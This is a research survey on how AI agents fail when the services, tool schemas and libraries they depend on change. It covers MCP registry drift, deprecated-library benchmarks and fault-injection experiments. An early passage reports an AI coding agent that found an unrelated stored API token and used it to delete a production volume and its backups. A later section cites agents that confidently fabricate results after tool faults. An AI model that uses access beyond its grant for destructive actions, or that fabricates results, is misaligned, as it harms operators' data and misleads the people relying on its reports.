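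In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task when it found that two sets of credentials did not match. It searched for another way in, found an API token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This also deleted the backups. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) reports that Railway's API did not require confirmation and that nothing limited what the token could do. PocketOS later restored a partial backup, with large gaps in the data.

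Crane asked the agent for an explanation. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* quotes the agent's reply at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of the system that developers use for tests. It had not checked whether the live system shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation.

Crane's account contains no evidence that such a deletion had ever been confined to staging. As far as anyone has shown, the agent's assumption was a guess, and a more recent knowledge cutoff would not have corrected it. Reading the documentation first might have, and doing so also catches many stale beliefs.

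The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong inside it, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible account that may not match the process that led to the deletion. Crane puts much of the blame on the infrastructure and argues that prompt instructions are only advisory, so firm limits have to be built into the API. PocketOS had not known how much the token could do, according to Blaze Media, so the company had also made an unchecked assumption. IBTimes UK notes that other commentators did not rule out user error.

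### Abandoned names that someone else takes over

A reference to a closed service usually causes an error, but it becomes dangerous if someone else can register the abandoned name. Web domains expire when the owner stops paying, and some package indexes and model-sharing sites release the names of deleted accounts. The old name remains in documentation, code and notes, and may also remain in a model's weights. An agent that uses it can then receive false data or harmful code from the new owner. Because the request succeeds, the agent gets no sign that anything has changed.

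In May 2022, an attacker took over `ctx`, a small Python package, by buying the expired domain used for its maintainer's email address. This let the attacker receive the maintainer's email and reset his password at the Python Package Index, the main public repository of Python packages. New versions of `ctx` then sent the attacker each user's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

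No agent took part in this attack, but an agent that installs packages by name from memory is vulnerable to the same method. Checking that the name still exists would not reveal the attack, because the name does still exist. A program is safer if it also compares the download with a stored checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if someone replaces the file.

### How common such failures are

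None of these accounts gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many agents called a changed service and how many handled the change, and developers rarely write about the agents that did. Companies that sell monitoring also have a reason to publish failures their products would have caught.

Quiet failures are probably under-reported because people can only report failures they notice. Suppose, for illustration, that loud and quiet failures are equally common, and that operators notice 90% of the loud ones but only 20% of the quiet ones. If they write about the same share of the failures they notice of each kind, about 82% of published cases will be loud. The real percentages are unknown, but the long delays at SaaStr and at CueAPI's unnamed agency suggest that other quiet failures have gone unnoticed for months.

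A complete log of one system avoids part of this problem, because its author does not pick only the most striking incidents. Wu kept such a log for a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. The system had 22 incidents in eight weeks, despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. At least 28 times, an error signal failed to reach a person in a form they could act on.

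Wu's log covers silent failures of every kind, so it does not give a rate for those caused by changed services either. It also describes a single system, and even its unusually attentive operator could record only the failures that were eventually discovered.

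## Measurements of how often live services and tool listings change

Case reports show that services change while agents depend on them, but they do not show how often. Researchers have measured this by calling the same services again after some time and by comparing successive copies of a public listing. Many changes do no harm, so the measured rates of change are not rates of agent failure.

### An early benchmark and its failing APIs

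The ToolBench benchmark tests how well language models use tools, using thousands of real APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. Some months after its release, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the test with the original models and settings. All four methods tested scored lower than in the published results.

To look for the cause, they had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the original APIs and sorted the replies by keyword. Of these calls, 44.4% succeeded. The other 55.6% failed for reasons that included unavailable APIs, refused authorisation, and parsing errors caused by the local copies of the documentation. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later cited the whole 55.6% as APIs that are no longer available, which overstates the evidence. The figure is also not a rate of decay, which would require knowing how many of the same calls worked when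 ToolBench came out.

Guo and colleagues then disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools, and the models solved markedly fewer tasks. But ToolBench's automatic grader was also unreliable. Three runs of one method on the same tasks scored 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5%. Failing APIs probably explain part of the original decline, but these results don't show how much.

StableToolBench answers API calls from a store of about 165,000 earlier replies when it can. Otherwise it tries the real API, and if that fails, it uses a language model to imitate the API. For the follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) crawled RapidAPI again and used replies from some 7,500 APIs to train a model specifically for this imitation. Fixed or imitated tools make scores comparable over time, but they also let an agent do well on the benchmark without having to cope with a changed service.

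### Remote servers and installable packages

A provider can host an MCP server, or a user can install it as a package and run it locally. Mo and colleagues expected MCP to be more stable than older APIs because developers can maintain servers like packages. Later measurements give only limited support to that expectation.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote servers from Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that responded validly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a 28% drop in the number of working servers. At a constant rate, that would be a half-life of about 23 weeks, or 1.6 failures per server per year, eight times the illustrative rate of 0.2 in the earlier calculations.

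Some of these failures may have been temporary. The most common errors were "bad request" (18.9%) and "internal server error" (16.7%). Liu and colleagues attribute both to deployments that broke as the servers evolved, but a "bad request" could also come from a working server that expects a different kind of request. In either case the caller gets an explicit error, so the failure is easy to detect.

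For installable servers, the researchers collected 9,273 versions of 515 packages. Between each package's first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. The time between those versions varies by package, so these figures are not yearly rates. The most common changes were reworded descriptions and new tools, so many of the changes would not break an old call.

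Keeping an old version of a package installed avoids changes to its tool definitions, but doesn't preserve the services that the package calls. Old versions often stopped working because they contained addresses that were no longer valid or relied on other software that had changed, so Liu and colleagues had a language model write simulated updates for their benchmark instead of using the real old versions.

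Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, looked more closely at which changes would break an old call. They compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 MCP packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found 2,004 changes to existing tools:

| What changed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the description or title | 807 | 40% |
| The input schema, with every old call still valid | 580 | 29% |
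| The input schema, with old calls invalid or their validity unproven | 617 | 31% |

At most about a third of the changes would therefore make a schema check reject a previously correct call. The official reference servers had 109 changes in 337 release pairs, while popular third-party servers had 1,895 in 228 pairs, about 26 times as many per pair. Part of this gap comes from counting each tool separately. One server for automating mobile phones, for example, added two arguments to 37 of its tools. Ameur and colleagues did not choose their packages at random and do not offer the counts as an estimate for all MCP servers.

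### The same call with a different result

A service can return different results even when its interface stays the same. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DynamicMCPBench* using recordings of agents that had completed tasks on live MCP servers. They re-ran 246 recordings, at most three per server, without a language model and compared the new results with the old ones. Of the 938 calls that completed, on 113 servers, 33% returned an identical result and 67% succeeded but returned a different one. Four calls (0.4%) failed because of a changed schema or missing data.

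The researchers do not state how much time passed between recording and re-run, so readers cannot convert the 67% into a rate or use it to set a TTL. The same figure would imply a much faster rate over one day than over six months.

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not identify, and they left these out of the percentages. A single retry was not enough to distinguish a network fault from a usage limit or a permanent shutdown. If all 320 were lasting failures, the broken share would be 26% instead of 0.4%. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the servers still work but return different answers without notice. The completed calls support this, but the evidence on how many servers had shut down permanently is much weaker. For security servers, for instance, 7 calls were completed and 69 failed for unknown reasons.

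The share of identical results also varied widely by subject:

| Domain | Completed calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tooling | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tooling | 115 | 36% |
| Industry and business | 41 | 29% |
| Reference and general knowledge | 48 | 27% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
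| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| Other | 61 | 43% |

Developer tools often serve versioned content that rarely changes after publication, while many scholarly and government sources return ranked search results. Repeated finance calls returned the same result more often than repeated legal calls, although prices change faster than statutes. The differences in reproducibility therefore probably reflect how servers rank and present results as well as how quickly the facts change.

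Law servers account for 46% of all completed calls, and most of those calls come from one publisher's servers for different countries. Some of these servers reproduced their results perfectly, and others almost never did. Without the law servers, the overall share of identical results would be about 38%.

### Live data and changed behaviour

Among the completed calls, changed results outnumbered identified breakages by more than 150 to one, so an agent that reuses a stored result will seldom get an error warning that the result is out of date. The 67% is how often a stored result would differ from a new one, not how often a new call fails without an error.

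A change in a result may not matter to the task. This was true of many of the changed web pages that Mansoor and colleagues compared. A search may return the same documents in a different order, or a page may have a new timestamp.

The "drifted" category in DynamicMCPBench includes both live data, such as a new weather forecast each day, and changed behaviour, such as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Repeating the call protects an agent only against outdated data. An operator can start to separate the two by regularly repeating a query whose correct answer is fixed, such as the temperature in a city at noon on a past date. If the answer jumps from 20 to 68, the unit has probably changed.

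*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents several changes in behaviour found by running successive releases of the same server. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. An agent that learned the call on the newer version could publish confidential code if its operator went back to the older one.

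In this case the tool's definition changed along with the default, so carefully comparing the two definitions could have revealed the change. But comparing definitions cannot detect a change in the code behind an unchanged schema, as *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* points out. For example, a call to version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, altered data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call.

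These are selected cases, so they do not show how often this happens. The re-run by Kamiński and colleagues cannot show it either, because they never repeated calls to servers that can change data, where a new default may do the most damage.

### An MCP registry over 89 days

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers. Each entry includes a version and a description of at most 100 characters, but not the server's list of tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Over that period, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it.

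For each copy, Bharti computed one checksum of the whole entry and another of the description alone. He then followed groups of servers from a starting date and counted those whose checksum had changed at least once:

| Time since start | Any part of the entry changed | Description changed | Prediction for any part from the average daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% | 35.8% |
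| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% | 58.7% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% | 73.1% |

The 30-day figure for whole entries is the most reliable, because three groups from separate periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures come from nine overlapping groups that started when the registry was still small.

A few entries in the registry account for most of the changes. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed for long enough never changed, and the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes. The prediction assumes that about 1.5% of entries change each day and that every entry is equally likely to be among them, so it overestimates how many entries change at least once. For example, if a catalogue of 100 entries has 50 changes in a month, about 39 entries will change at least once if the changes fall at random, but only five will if the same five entries account for every change.

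The staleness formula needs a separate change rate for each service, because an average over many services overstates the risk for most of them and understates it for the few that change most often.

### Why re-checking past changers misses most changes

When only a limited number of checks is possible, prioritizing servers that have changed before can miss most of those whose descriptions change later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first part of the period and selected the top 5%. This group included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, and about 10% when new servers were also counted.

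Descriptions that had changed in the first half of the period were about five times as likely as the others to change in the second half (13.8% compared with 2.8%). But only 5% of servers had an earlier change. In a catalogue of 1,000 entries with those proportions, the 50 entries with an earlier change would account for about 7 later changes, and the other 950 for about 27. Checking only those 50 would find roughly a fifth of the later changes.

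New servers account for most of the remaining gap. About half of the servers that changed later had joined after Bharti made the ranking, so it could not include them. New servers also change more often than established ones. In one group that he followed throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Bharti therefore recommends comparing every description's checksum with a stored one and also regularly sweeping the whole catalogue.

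Bharti also found that a new record can already be out of date. Of the 18,543 assessments of server descriptions that his scanner had stored, 747 referred to text the registry no longer published. About half of those were outdated when the scanner made them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. He has not released these data, and they come from a single system. Still, they show why a note should include the date of its source as well as the date the agent wrote it.

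### Comparing the rates

Each of these studies counts a different event, and the events have different consequences for an agent with old knowledge:

| Event | Share | Period | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry description changes (Bharti) | 3.3% of entries | 30 days | Usually none on a call, though the agent may choose the wrong server |
| Tool modified or retired (Liu and colleagues) | 54.6% of original tools | First to latest version | From none to an explicit error |
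| Repeated call returns something else (Kamiński and colleagues) | 67% of completed calls | Not stated | A remembered result may be wrong, while a new call is usually fine |
| Remote server stops responding (Liu and colleagues) | 28% net loss of working servers | 11 weeks | An explicit error, unless a wrapper hides it |

Many servers seem to stay listed after they stop working. Only 0.7% of servers had disappeared from the official registry by the end of Bharti's 89 days, while the Smithery servers failed far more often over a similar period. The comparison is rough because the two catalogues differ.

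None of these samples represents the paid commercial APIs that many businesses depend on. Public catalogues include abandoned experiments and hobby projects, so commercial services probably shut down less often, but they may change more. Liu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that servers requiring an access key usually receive more frequent updates because companies or institutions maintain them.

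An operator can track breaking changes in the services an agent uses, but a small number of services gives only a rough estimate of how often those changes happen. If ten services run for a year without a breaking change, the true average rate could still be as high as 0.3 changes per service per year, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take three years without a breaking change in any of the ten services.

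## Experiments on models writing code for libraries that have changed

The most precise measurements of stale knowledge involve software libraries rather than live services. A library is a package of code that other programs use, and the functions it offers are its API.

Researchers can study the effects of a library change closely because old releases stay available. Each release has a version number and a date, and usually a list of changes. Researchers can install a release from 2021 beside the current one and run the same code on both, which they can't do with a web service. *When LLMs Lag Behind* ran each generated example in the release that introduced the change under test.

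Running the code still misses many outdated calls, because libraries often keep old functions working. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes through successive releases of 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still ran for a time after the maintainers announced its deprecation. SciPy, for example, removed the original definition of one function in version 1.8.0 but redirected the old name, so old code kept running. In Gensim, by contrast, an old call stopped working in version 1.0.0, although its definition stayed in the source code until 4.0.0.

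A test that checks only whether code works will accept a lot of outdated code. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measures this effect by scoring the same answers twice. One customised model passed 74.4% of tasks that involved migrating code between versions when deprecated calls counted as correct, and 45.1% when they did not.

### Why models prefer old usage

A language model learns to predict the next call by training on a large collection of public code, which mixes many versions of each library. A two-month-old function appears in little of that code, while its predecessor may have years of examples.

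Developers also upgrade slowly, so public code keeps accumulating old calls after a library changes. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files that list the packages GitHub projects need. Many pinned a library to one version, and a large share of the pinned versions were well behind the latest release.

Training doesn't sort examples by library version, and prompts rarely state the version, so the model has to infer which one the programmer uses from the surrounding code. If that code looks old, an old call is a reasonable prediction.

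Old usage does not always outnumber new usage, though. In the 2025 conference paper *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated functions and their replacements. They found 9,022 pieces of code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. The models they tested still wrote many deprecated calls, so the overall counts cannot fully explain why models use outdated functions.

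### The effect of old code in the prompt

The 145 pairs came from eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Wang and colleagues cut off each piece of code just before the relevant call and asked seven models to write the next line. Six were small open models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the seventh was the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. All are far behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. However, the design separates two influences that later work often mixes.

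Most completions called neither the deprecated function nor the new one. Among the 9% to 23% that called one of the two, 25% to 38% used the deprecated function, depending on the model. Deprecated calls made up only about 3% to 8% of all completions.

The rate depended heavily on the code in the prompt:

| Model | Deprecated calls after old code | After up-to-date code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
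| CodeGen-6b | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from old code. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%.

For the six open models, Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model gave to the deprecated name and its replacement. The deprecated name was significantly more likely after old code, and the replacement was significantly more likely after up-to-date code. The models had learned both names, and the preceding variables and function calls determined which one they used. A programmer who asks for help with an old file is therefore the most likely to get a deprecated call. This is harmless if the project still uses the old library version, but it causes problems during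 an upgrade.

The share of deprecated calls also varied by library. They made up less than 25% of the relevant completions for TensorFlow but 40% to 100% for Transformers, a library for running language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse two functions more often when both appear in similar code, as happens when maintainers only move a function. Their similarity scores support this only loosely, because seaborn and NumPy had almost the same score, but deprecated calls made up 20% to 60% of the relevant completions for seaborn and less than 20% for NumPy.

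### One PyTorch function under three names

PyTorch, a machine learning library, has renamed its least-squares function twice. The function finds the numbers that best fit a set of data, such as the slope of a line through several points. It was once called `torch.gels`. The maintainers deprecated that name in favour of `torch.lstsq` in version 1.2 (August 2019), then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June 2021).

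A model that learned from 2020 code to replace `gels` with `lstsq` was right at the time, but `lstsq` has since been replaced too. Knowledge of a correction can become stale in the same way as knowledge of the original call.

Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe the second change, from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, as a move that left the function's parameters unchanged. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.lstsq*, the new function takes its two arguments in the opposite order and returns different additional information. PyTorch's example call for the old function is `X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)`, and its example for the new one is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`.

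A model that updates only part of the call can turn a loud failure into a quiet one:

| What the model writes | What happens in a current version |
|---|---|
| `X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)` | An error, because the function is gone |
| `X, _ = torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` | An error, because the new function returns more than two values |
| `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).solution` | The code runs and solves the wrong problem |
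| `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution` | The code runs and solves the right problem |

Suppose A holds hours worked (1, 2 and 3) and B holds pay in dollars (20, 40 and 60). The correct call returns 20, the pay per hour. With the arguments swapped, the function returns 0.05, the hours per dollar. Both results are single numbers, so a check on the type or shape of the output passes. A program that uses 0.05 to predict the pay for eight hours will print 40 cents instead of $160.

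`torch.lstsq`, in the first row of the table, still worked between its deprecation in 2021 and its removal, so a test run during that period would have produced at most a warning. A user in the forum thread *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results* said from memory that it was removed in version 1.13.

### Stating the version in the prompt

If models write old calls because they lack information about which version a project uses, stating the version should help. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt named the library version, and hidden tests ran the model's code in that version. The versions were released between 2014 and 2023, so most of the models had probably been trained on code for them.

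In July 2025, the strongest models solved about half of the problems on the first attempt. OpenAI's o1 reached 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0%, GPT-4o 49.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8% and GPT-4.1 48.5%. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with seaborn 0.13.0. It set the smoothing with the `bw` parameter, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

These scores do not show how many failures came from confusion about versions, because the benchmark has no matching set of problems about unchanged functions and a model can also fail a hidden test through an ordinary programming mistake. Comparing types of change is more informative. Without a second attempt, models solved 55% to 65% of the problems about changed behaviour but only 25% to 50% of those about new features, for which public code is presumably scarcest. However, few of the benchmark's problems were about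 changed behaviour.

For LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues recorded which functions existed in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and what parameters each took. They then compared how 13 models did on functions that stayed the same throughout and on functions that were added, removed or altered. The models had to fill in a missing call, name a function from its description and list a function's parameters from memory.

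| Model | Average score, unchanged functions | Average score, changed functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |

Several of these models date from 2026, and the newest, GPT-5.5, is from April. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do much better than GPT-4.1, while Qwen3.5 397B does slightly worse. But all of them score lower on functions that have changed.

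Naming the library version made almost no difference. On changed PyTorch functions, it raised accuracy at filling in calls by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a description of the wanted function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across the models. That gain mostly reflects a clearer task, since the description tells the model what the missing call should do but, unlike current documentation, does not contain the new call itself.

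### Knowledge that is thin before the cutoff

To test whether the gap arose because the newest releases came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, Cipollone and colleagues sorted the releases by their distance from each model's cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every release in the benchmark, but their scores on changed functions were still lower for newer releases. Scores on unchanged functions stayed level.

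For models with a cutoff inside the period, scores on changed functions fell by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Because the decline starts before the cutoff, a function that changed six months before it may be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as one that changed just after it.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code developers had written for each version by the time of training. They inferred this by ruling out the cutoff as the cause. They did not count examples in the training data, which the companies do not publish. The explanation fits the results for the three sizes of Qwen3.5, where the larger models scored higher overall but their scores declined just as steeply.

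Few of the errors were outdated names. When GPT-5.5 filled in calls to changed PyTorch functions, 90.4% of its answers were correct, 5.1% named a different function that existed in the requested version, 3.7% named a function that had never existed in any version examined, and only 0.4% named one that existed only in other versions. Wang and colleagues found a higher rate of outdated names, 25% to 38%, but they counted only answers that used one of two paired functions, and they tested much weaker models.

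Version confusion was more common in the details of a call. When GPT-5.1 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 12.2% of the parameters it listed belonged to a different version of the same function. For GPT-5.5, the share was 6.3%.

According to Cipollone and colleagues, models that haven't learned a new function tend to use a familiar one that exists in most versions. The code may then run without any sign of this gap. It may even do what the programmer wanted and still be marked wrong, because the benchmark accepts only the function that the original code used. The scores therefore measure what a model has learned about the library more directly than how often its code breaks.

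More reasoning raised the scores, but the gap still grew from the oldest PyTorch release to the newest. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points without a reasoning budget and from 5.2 to 21.7 points with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points without one and from 4.7 to 10.9 points with one.

In a further test, Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and 16,444 PyTorch prompts that each stated the version. The model never used the tool. It only had to fill in a single call each time, so a coding agent working on a whole project might behave differently. The researchers leave tests of complete agents to future work, and their results for 2026 models cover only single answers.

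### What carries over to web services

The percentages do not apply to agents that call web services. The researchers chose functions that had changed, in heavily used libraries, so the scores don't measure how often an agent will meet a changed endpoint. The explanation for the errors probably still applies. If few public projects use a service, the old call could remain more familiar than the new one for years after a change, though none of these experiments tested this.

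A team can pin a library to the version its code was written for and upgrade when it chooses. For such a team an old call may be correct, so a model that always wrote the newest form would also make mistakes. Most web services cannot be pinned this way, because a change usually reaches every caller at once unless the provider keeps the old version running. Pinning the wrapper does not help if the service behind it changes, as Liu and colleagues found with old releases of MCP packages.

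A coding agent can also run its code and read the error. When models failed, Misra and colleagues gave them the error from a short visible test. This raised success on the hidden tests from 48.5% to 63.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 48.8% to 65.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though some repairs passed only the visible test. Agents with a search tool also usually did better when they could run code in a sandbox (an isolated environment). GPT-4o with one search tool rose from 25.4% to 50.0%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro with a different one fell from 46.5% to 44.4%.

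An agent that books flights cannot experiment as freely, because a trial call may buy a ticket. It is also less likely to get an error when it uses a wrong name. A Python function normally rejects a parameter name it does not recognise, but most of the research APIs that Dip and colleagues tested accepted at least one wrong filter name. The gains from running code therefore likely overstate how well an agent will recover from a changed service.

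An agent's context often contains its own earlier calls, which may influence its next prediction much as old surrounding code influenced the models that Wang and colleagues tested. This could explain why the calendar agent kept writing `attendees` after it had received the new definition.

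## Experiments on agents whose tools fail or change

The coding experiments mostly scored single answers, but an agent in the middle of a task also has to notice that a call went wrong and decide what to do next. Researchers study this by fault injection, in which a layer of software between the agent and its tools returns an error or a false value at a chosen moment instead of the real result. Since the researchers know which result is false, they can tell whether the agent noticed it, which is seldom possible with a live service.

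### One fault in the middle of a task

For *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The benchmark's simulated environments, which include a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform, run as ordinary Python programs. Each task has several user requests, typically five.

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. One model in each pair is a reasoning variant, which works through a problem in text before it answers. None of the six was at the frontier by late 2026. Each model did every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, for 240 trials per model. The Claude pair repeated all of its trials with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to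 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

The corrupted values had the right type and shape. The software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The other three faults each returned an explicit error.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Agent treats it as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
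|---|---|---|---|
| None | The real result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | An error that rejects an unknown argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | A plausible wrong result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

### How often agents notice

A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given the call, the result and the agent's next words, but was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded.

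The 26.8% in the first row is the rate at which agents reported a problem although the call had succeeded. Agents that often report problems with correct results will also flag some wrong ones by coincidence, so the 58.8% rate for corrupted values overstates how many they detected. If agents are equally likely to make such spurious reports whether or not the value is wrong, they detected (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the corrupted values. The same correction lowers the rate for explicit errors only from 91.3% to about 88%. An operator who used the agents' reports as an alarm would also get a false alarm for roughly one correct result in four.

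The three explicit errors call for different responses. A retry may fix a timeout, but a missing tool requires a new plan, and a renamed parameter requires a rewritten call. Agents nevertheless noticed all three at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to what a result contains. To notice a wrong value, an agent must compare it with something else it knows, such as comparing a fuel level with the size of the tank.

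*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly attributes invented answers to agents accepting faulty data when they first receive it, before any retry, and building on it. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident fabrication. The same study warns against relying on language models to classify behaviour. Two such judges agreed only moderately about what an agent had done (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they reached 0.91 when they compared its answer with the correct one. Kraishan's judge and human coder reached 0.69, so the detection rates in that work are less precise than the reported figures imply.

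### How often agents recover

Kraishan counted a run as recovered only if every field in the environment's final state matched the state the same model had reached in a fault-free run of the same task. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the task was already too hard for the model.

Even without faults, however, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking and 41.7% for three of the other models. The recovery rate after a timeout was 59.6%, which is 3.7 points below the fault-free figure and within the models' ordinary variation. Timeouts therefore don't explain all the runs that failed to recover. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate.

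Corrupted values left most end states intact because the fault changed only what the agent read. An agent that receives a wrong fuel level may repeat it to the user, but the run still counts as recovered if every setting is correct. The theatre's agent would also pass such a test because it changed nothing on the platform after April.

Agents also took more steps than in fault-free runs, about half a step more after a timeout or a corrupted value, 1.5 more after a missing tool and 1.9 more after a renamed parameter. (*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests software that repairs calls after such a renaming.) Depending on the fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. They nearly always changed the arguments, and fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical calls. Kraishan gives no comparable figure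 for fault-free runs, where some tasks may require several calls to one tool.

Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often than agents that did not, but this advantage was too small to distinguish from chance once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not. These overall rates are misleading because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice but seldom changed the end state.

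Reasoning variants did no better than the standard variants they were paired with. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, they noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, well within the margin of error. The gap in noticing faults was largest for Qwen3, whose reasoning variant noticed 67.5% of them and whose standard variant noticed 84.0%. Part of this gap may arise because an agent that spots a fault but doesn't mention it is counted as not noticing.

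Each fault in this experiment occurred once, and later calls behaved normally. Kraishan calls a missing tool the one fault that no retry can undo, but even that condition is closer to a brief outage than to a shutdown. A permanent fault can go unnoticed through repeated calls, because an agent's misses are not independent when the tool returns the same false result every time. If they were independent, an agent that missed 41% of wrong values would miss four in a row less than 3% of the time. The theatre's agent read the same empty list every evening and had the same innocent explanation for it.

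### Temporary and permanent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested permanent faults directly and used stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools modelled on real APIs. A typical task is to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Each task has one fault-free version and four faulty ones, making 2,000 test cases.

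A fault in ToolMaze is either an explicit error or a well-formed wrong result, and it affects either the first call to a tool or every call. An agent recovers from a temporary fault by trying again. After a permanent one, it has to use another tool, or stop if there is none. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| Duration of the fault | Explicit error | Wrong result |
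|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Scores were lower still without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the fault-free tasks, 49% of those with a temporary error, 27% of those with a permanent error, and about 6% of those with a wrong result, whether temporary or permanent.

In their instructions for generating wrong results, Zhu and colleagues required that common sense or basic logic be enough to detect each error. For example, a price may be negative, a request for Beijing's weather may return Tokyo's, or a list of two items may give its total as ten. Stale data is rarely this easy to detect, because yesterday's fare is still plausible. Agents would probably recover from real stale data even less often than the table suggests.

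Wrong results did far more damage in ToolMaze than in Kraishan's trials, where they barely changed the end state. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues corrupted values in ToolMaze that later steps depend on. For example, an agent that accepted a false price went on to convert it and send it.

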